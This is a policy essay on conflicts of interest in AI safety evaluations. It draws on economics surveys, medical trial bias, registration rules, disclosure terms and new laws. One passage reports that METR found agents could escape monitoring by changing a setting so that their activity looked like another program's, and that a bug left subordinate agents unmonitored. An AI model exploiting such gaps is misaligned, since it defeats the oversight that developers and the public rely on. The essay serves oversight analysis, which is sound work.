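Barrios and colleagues measured how different conflicts of interest affect trust. They surveyed 1,500 members of the American public and two groups of economists, one drawn from leading research networks. Only 18% of the economists in that group and 8% of the other economists responded. Participants rated how much they believed an imaginary article, then learned of a conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust.

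On average, trust fell by 28%, though the exact figure depends on the researchers' choice to count "somewhat" less trust as a fall of 20% and "seriously" less as 50%.

Control over the paper affected trust more than payment did. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by 44%. Trust fell by 52% if the company that supplied the data could review the paper before the results became public, and rose by 12% if the company had waived that right. If readers of AI reports react similarly, the veto that Anthropic kept over METR's May review may have reduced that review's credibility more than a fee would have.

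Participants gave too little credit to findings against a sponsor's interest. When a paper on ride-sharing relied on private data, trust fell by 27% if the results favoured the industry and by 13% if they didn't. Under the weighting rule, an unfavourable finding that the company could have blocked should gain trust. Some participants may have objected instead that nobody else could check the data. In another example, a researcher who had written a book praising higher taxes published a new study of them. Economists trusted the study slightly more if it contradicted the book, but the public trusted it 19% less either way.

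Economists were also more lenient about conflicts of interest in their own field. For a paper on a supermarket merger whose author had earned $400,000 as a witness for a private company, trust fell by 23% among specialists in competition between firms and by 39% among financial economists. For a paper on a trading strategy whose author had received a $1 million consulting fee, trust fell by 36% among the competition specialists and by 15% among the financial economists. AI researchers may be similarly lenient about arrangements that are normal in their own field.

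### Does the discount match the bias?

The 28% fall understates the full discount, because participants already suspected some conflicts when they gave their first answer. If *r* is the fall in trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to have conflicts, the discount compared with a paper known to be free of conflicts is

*r* / (1 − λ(1 − *r*)).

Barrios and colleagues found potential conflicts in 39% of recent papers in a leading economics journal. Using that share as λ, with *r* at 0.28, the discount is also 39%. A reply in ProMarket, an economics publication, questions the model's assumptions and points to λ as a central one. But the discount isn't very sensitive to λ. It would be 35% if λ were 0.29, the share in a second journal.

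Barrios and colleagues examined whether such discounts are justified by gathering 53 medical papers that compared sponsored and unsponsored studies. The odds of a favourable result were 1.26 times as high in sponsored randomized trials as in unsponsored ones. If half of unsponsored trials favour a drug, about 56% of sponsored ones do. Sponsors would produce the same difference by turning about 12% of unfavourable results into favourable ones.

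The economists' model shows what this should do to a reader's beliefs. Suppose a study detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time, and the reader starts at 50%. A favourable result from an unsponsored study should raise that to 94%. With the sponsor's influence, it should rise only to about 84%, which is a discount of 11%. The same calculation for other kinds of study gives larger discounts:

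| Kind of medical study | Odds ratio for favourable results | Discount this would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 1.26 | 11% |
| Studies of whether a drug is worth its cost | 2.09 | 26% |
| Observational studies | 22.4 | 45% |

A discount of 39% is therefore much too large for randomized trials but may be about right for observational studies. These figures treat the whole difference as bias, although some of it may arise because companies study better drugs. The odds ratio of 22.4 is also so extreme that other studies may not find one as large. Most AI evaluations probably deserve a larger discount than a registered drug trial, because testers have more freedom over what to measure and how hard to try.

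Barrios and colleagues also tested their survey against research on central banks, whose employees tend to find larger benefits from the banks' own policies. The model implied that trust in such papers should fall by 16%. They compared this with a fall of 14.5% for an economist who had testified for the US government. That figure is halfway between the 8% fall when the survey didn't mention payment and the 21% fall when it did, and both of those are further from 16% than the midpoint is.

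Readers may also act differently from how they answer surveys. Papers with conflicts of interest in the two economics journals got about as many citations as the others. In medicine, disclosing ties to industry made a digest for family doctors only 7% to 16.5% less likely to recommend an article. People may trust a paper less when a survey points out its conflict, but overlook the conflict when they are looking for something to cite.

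### Reading a developer's report beside a critical review

A reader who has both a developer's reassuring risk report and an outside review that criticizes it could proceed as follows:

1. Before reading the conclusions, find out what each side would like to be true, who could have blocked or edited each document, and whether either side could have run further tests without reporting them.
2. Check that both documents are about the same thing. They may cover different versions of the model, different dates or different dangers, or one may judge the risk while the other judges the argument. In May, METR criticized Anthropic's survey but agreed that the risk was low.
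3. Note what each side concedes. A weakness that the developer admits, or a reassuring fact that the critic accepts, deserves extra weight if that side could have left it out and nobody else was about to reveal it.
4. For each remaining disagreement, look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting either side, such as published data or a test that others have repeated. If the evidence is secret, find out whether the reviewer saw it and could report what it implied.
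5. Estimate how likely each document would have been to appear, with the findings it has, if the risk were high and if it were low. Multiply the starting odds by both ratios, counting any shared evidence once.
6. Repeat the calculation with less trusting assumptions about each side. If the answer changes a lot, give a range.

Suppose the reader starts with a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. The developer would publish a reassuring report 95% of the time if the model were safe and 60% of the time if it were dangerous, so seeing one lowers the chance to about 7%. The reviewer then finds serious gaps in the developer's argument, which would happen 50% of the time if the model were safe and 80% if it were dangerous. This brings the chance back to about 10%. The review has cancelled the developer's reassurance, but it hasn't shown that the model is more dangerous than the reader first thought.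 To show that, the reviewer would need evidence about the model itself.

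## Rules meant to make unfavourable results public

Readers can't recover unpublished results by weighing the published reports more carefully. Medical journals and lawmakers have tried to solve this problem with rules, and AI evaluators now want similar ones. Each rule removes one of a sponsor's choices and usually leaves the others in place.

### Registering trials and reporting their results

In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of JAMA and The Lancet, announced that its journals would refuse to publish a trial unless the sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began from July 2005. A registry entry lists the treatment, the kind of patients and the main outcome, so anyone can see that the trial exists and check whether the published article gives the planned outcome as its main result.

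Journals can refuse to publish unregistered trials, but they can't make a company submit a registered trial for publication. Under a law the US Congress passed in 2007, sponsors of most drug and device trials under the FDA's authority, apart from the earliest safety trials, must post summary results on a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov. They generally have a year after finishing data collection on the main outcome, and can be fined up to $10,000 for each day they are late.

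Many sponsors have missed the legal deadline for reporting clinical trial results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 64% of them, and on time for 41%. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, so much of the failure to report probably came from neglect rather than commercial interest. The government had not fined anyone, although it could have fined a sponsor that was a year late about $3.65 million.

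Even sponsors that comply fully can still choose the question, the researcher and the comparison. A company can follow the rules by registering a trial that compares its drug with a poorly chosen dose of a rival drug, then reporting the results on time. The law also left out most trials that had finished before 2007, so the public record has gaps for older drugs that doctors still prescribe. But registration seems to help with the choices it covers, since Oostrom found no average sponsorship effect among preregistered trials.

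### What a register of AI evaluations would record

An equivalent register for AI would need an entry before each important test began, containing:

- the exact version of the model and the safeguards switched on
- the claim under test and the result that would count against it
- how hard the testers will try, including their tools, the number of attempts and the computing power
- who will run the test, who can block or redact the report, and when it is due

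The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it. A register would record much of that information before anyone had a reason to change it.

One current project comes close to registering its tests in advance. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people there for four months. Apollo announced beforehand that it would test four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert its controls during internal use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed this design, in which evaluators try to verify or refute what a developer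 says about safety. Because the claims are public, OpenAI can't replace an awkward question with an easier one unnoticed. A full register entry would also state what results would refute each claim. For example, another of the claims is that strong tests "do not elicit subversion", and readers should know beforehand whether one bad episode in 10,000 would refute it.

AI tests are easier to run in secret than drug trials, which can't easily enrol hundreds of patients unnoticed. A developer can run an evaluation overnight and register the test only if the result suggests it will pass. Auditors could discourage this by comparing the register with a random sample of the developer's computing records. The register would also need a limit, because developers run huge numbers of automated tests and registering them all would make the important ones hard to find. Covering only the tests cited in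 a risk report would still let the developer choose which to include. It would be better to cover every test of a listed danger on any model that the developer releases or uses widely within the company.

### From no notice to a full report

A register shows that an assessment exists, but how much the public learns from it depends on the contract. Charnock and colleagues describe four options. In the first, nobody outside learns that the assessment took place. In the second, the evaluator publishes only the developer's name, the purpose and the dates. The third is a summary report, which adds the main findings, the evaluator's access, the limitations and the recommendations. The fourth is a detailed report, which also gives the methods, evidence and reasoning.

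Under one proposal, detailed reports would appear at least every three months. The developer would also publish which recommendations it will follow, with a plan, and explain why it rejects any important ones. Otherwise a developer could allow an embarrassing report to appear and then ignore it.

The developer would have a limited time to correct factual errors and ask for redactions, and the evaluator would keep control of the text. If they couldn't settle a disagreement, the report could include both views. Redactions would be allowed only for a narrow set of reasons, but even these can mislead readers if they aren't marked. METR's report on four AI companies, for example, omits some supporting context without marking each omission.

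Charnock and colleagues want a statement on whether redactions affect the conclusions. Such a statement would help here, especially if the evaluator also said how. The redacted evidence could strengthen the published conclusion or make the model look more dangerous than the report suggests, and an evaluator could usually say which without revealing a secret.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's account of its agreement with OpenAI. Under the agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

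The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from errors by a confused or badly informed employee, but it also gives the company some control over testimony against it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

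### When a developer uses the exit clause

An exit clause lets a developer block an assessment's findings but not the notice that the assessment took place. In Dye's model, managers can hide bad news because investors don't know whether they have any news at all. But when a developer uses an exit clause, readers know from the notice that findings exist.

In the earlier example, an assessment gives a bad result 80% of the time if a model's risk is high and 20% of the time if it is low, and the reader starts out thinking high and low risk are equally likely. What the reader should conclude depends on how often the developer would also block a good report, perhaps to protect a trade secret.

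| What the developer blocks | Chance of high risk after a blocked report | Chance of high risk after a published good report |
|---|---|---|
| Only bad findings | 80% | 20% |
| Bad findings and a tenth of good ones | 75% | 20% |
| Bad findings and half of good ones | 60% | 20% |

If the developer blocks only bad findings, a careful reader ends up at 80%, just as if the developer had published them. Blocking helps the developer only if readers think there might have been an innocent reason for it.

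A published good report keeps its full weight as evidence in all three cases because the reader knows how many assessments there were. If the reader didn't know, a developer could hire three evaluators, block two reports and publish the third. A reader who saw only the good report would lower their risk estimate from 50% to 20%. A reader who also saw notices of the two blocked reports, and assumed that the developer blocked only bad findings, would instead raise it to 80%, provided the three evaluators' errors were independent.

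Findings vary by degree, and an exit clause most helps the developers with the worst findings. In the earlier example of risk scores from 0 to 100, if the need to protect a secret forced developers to block one assessment in ten, whatever the score, readers would again assume a score of about 76 for every developer that didn't publish. A developer that scored 80 would look only about 4 points safer than it was, but one that scored 99 would look about 23 points safer.

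These calculations assume that readers are suspicious when findings are withheld. But the players in Jin, Luca and Martin's game were often too trusting when nothing was disclosed, and Charnock and colleagues warn that saying only that a review occurred could create a false sense of security. The notice should therefore state that the developer blocked the findings. Otherwise readers might think that the evaluator ran out of time, or that both sides had agreed from the start to publish only the dates.

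Readers also need to know about an exit clause that the developer hasn't used, because an evaluator may soften a report to avoid having it blocked.

### What the evaluators asked for

Many evaluators want to rule out such clauses. On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The signers include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. More than 200 people have signed, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Transluce founded the Forum and is one of the four organizations now assessing OpenAI.

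The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find.
2. Each company should host several evaluators with different expertise, and let them publish where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
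3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, evidence, access and terms. The company may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a limited time. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to its board.
4. Companies should not retaliate, including through lawsuits, and evaluators should have funding that would survive an unflattering report.
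5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

The first and third conditions would remove the veto over publication, and the fourth addresses the evaluator's fear of not being invited back. The letter still lets the developer choose its evaluators and doesn't specify who sets the dates. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, which would keep the developer from choosing a favourable time for testing.

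The first condition, if applied strictly, could exclude some evaluators that companies have already chosen. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also partners with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the condition is too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the Forum's members share staff, board members and donors, and that some of their leaders used to work for AI companies. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI. The letter cites the Forum's own standard, AEF-1, as an example of good terms. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs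 at AI companies and pending job offers, and that its rules let donors hold undisclosed stakes in those companies.

These are real gaps, and a job offer can reward an evaluator without openly depending on the findings. But Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". METR has published several findings that embarrassed the companies it depends on. Few people have the necessary skills, so a ban on anyone with past ties to the industry would leave hardly any evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed, like the one some American bank examiners must observe.

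### What the accord and the laws require

Governments have responded differently to the demand for outside assessment, and most of their rules require little or no publication. The table compares these rules with the letter.

| | Who must publish what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' letter | Evaluators would publish findings and evidence, with narrow redactions | A request with no legal force |
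| White House accord | Nobody has to publish an audit | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | Developers publish summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | Voluntary, but one way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy | Signed, in effect from January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
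| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state publishes a register of auditors, but developers need not have an audit | Signed, with registration due by 2029 or somewhat earlier |

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House accord on 29 September. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Trump called the document "morally binding", but Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it carries no legal weight.

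A company could keep every promise in the accord while sharing its auditor's findings only with its board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st and to aim for a board committee meeting by the end of January, but Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that they set no date for finishing the audits.

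The framework that federal officials use to review the most advanced AI models is also confidential. In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

The EU code has stronger rules on testing than on publication. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. They send a full report on each model to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can see results that the public can't. But the code has little detail on what access an evaluator should have, and companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did in 2025.

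The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the strongest publication rule of the four. It requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may redact trade secrets and information that could harm security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for years, so a false reason for a redaction could later be discovered.

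The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which mainly requires developers to write a safety framework and follow it. The auditor isn't asked to judge how dangerous the models are, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass the audit with a dangerous model, and the published report would still be accurate.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The act forbids payment that depends on the result, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, and Illinois has no central pool like the one that paid auditors in Gujarat. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the act covers, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the largest AI developers it is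 trivial. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so it could go unenforced, like the reporting law for drug trials, if the office has other priorities.

California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to commission audits. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law will have to register, avoid interests that could impair their judgement, and keep their reports for at least ten years. Developers may want an audit because it could reduce their legal liability, but a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to commission one.

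That could change, because in September Governor Gavin Newsom sped up some of the deadlines and asked experts for further proposals within two months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists some ideas under consideration, including auditors based inside AI companies and independent checks on the risk assessments that developers already file with the state.

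### Secrets, cost and the right to refuse

The most common objection to publishing more is that it would reveal trade secrets, and every arrangement that requires detailed reports allows for them. But the developer is the first to decide what counts as a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators send a largely unredacted report to a government body when they find something serious that the developer won't fix. The Illinois act, by contrast, entitles state officials only to a redacted copy.

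The risk of helping an attacker is a better reason for secrecy, but it is often temporary. During three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that some AI agents could escape monitoring if a single setting was changed to make their activity look like it came from a different program. It also found a bug that left some subordinate agents' work unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. METR later described both flaws publicly. Redactions that expire once the developer has fixed the problem would protect the public without hiding the failure permanently.

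The cost is small for a large developer. Apollo's six people will do two person-years of work in four months, which would cost $1 million even at $500,000 per person per year. That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois covers. Skilled people and settled methods are much scarcer than money. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a complaint from TechNet, a technology industry group, that the bill would make auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's sponsor replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work.

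An accounting firm can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but that is easier than measuring how a model will behave. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the test settings. Compulsory publication would let readers see such weaknesses without fixing them.

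The most serious objection is that developers may stop inviting evaluators if the terms become too strict, since they can mostly refuse today. This is the best argument for an exit clause, which lets a developer block publication. Suppose every developer would accept an assessment with this clause and would block only bad findings. A blocked report would then raise the reader's estimate of the risk from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that developers can predict their results, and that without the clause everyone who expects a bad result refuses, along with 30% of those who expect a good one. A refusal would raise the estimate only to 66%. The developers that refused would also miss the chance to learn privately what was wrong with their models.

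The clause is therefore a reasonable concession to a developer that would otherwise refuse, if the evaluator can announce its use. It is a poor concession to offer Anthropic or OpenAI, because both have publicly promised outside evaluators more freedom than it allows. It would also make little sense in a compulsory audit, which the developer can't refuse.
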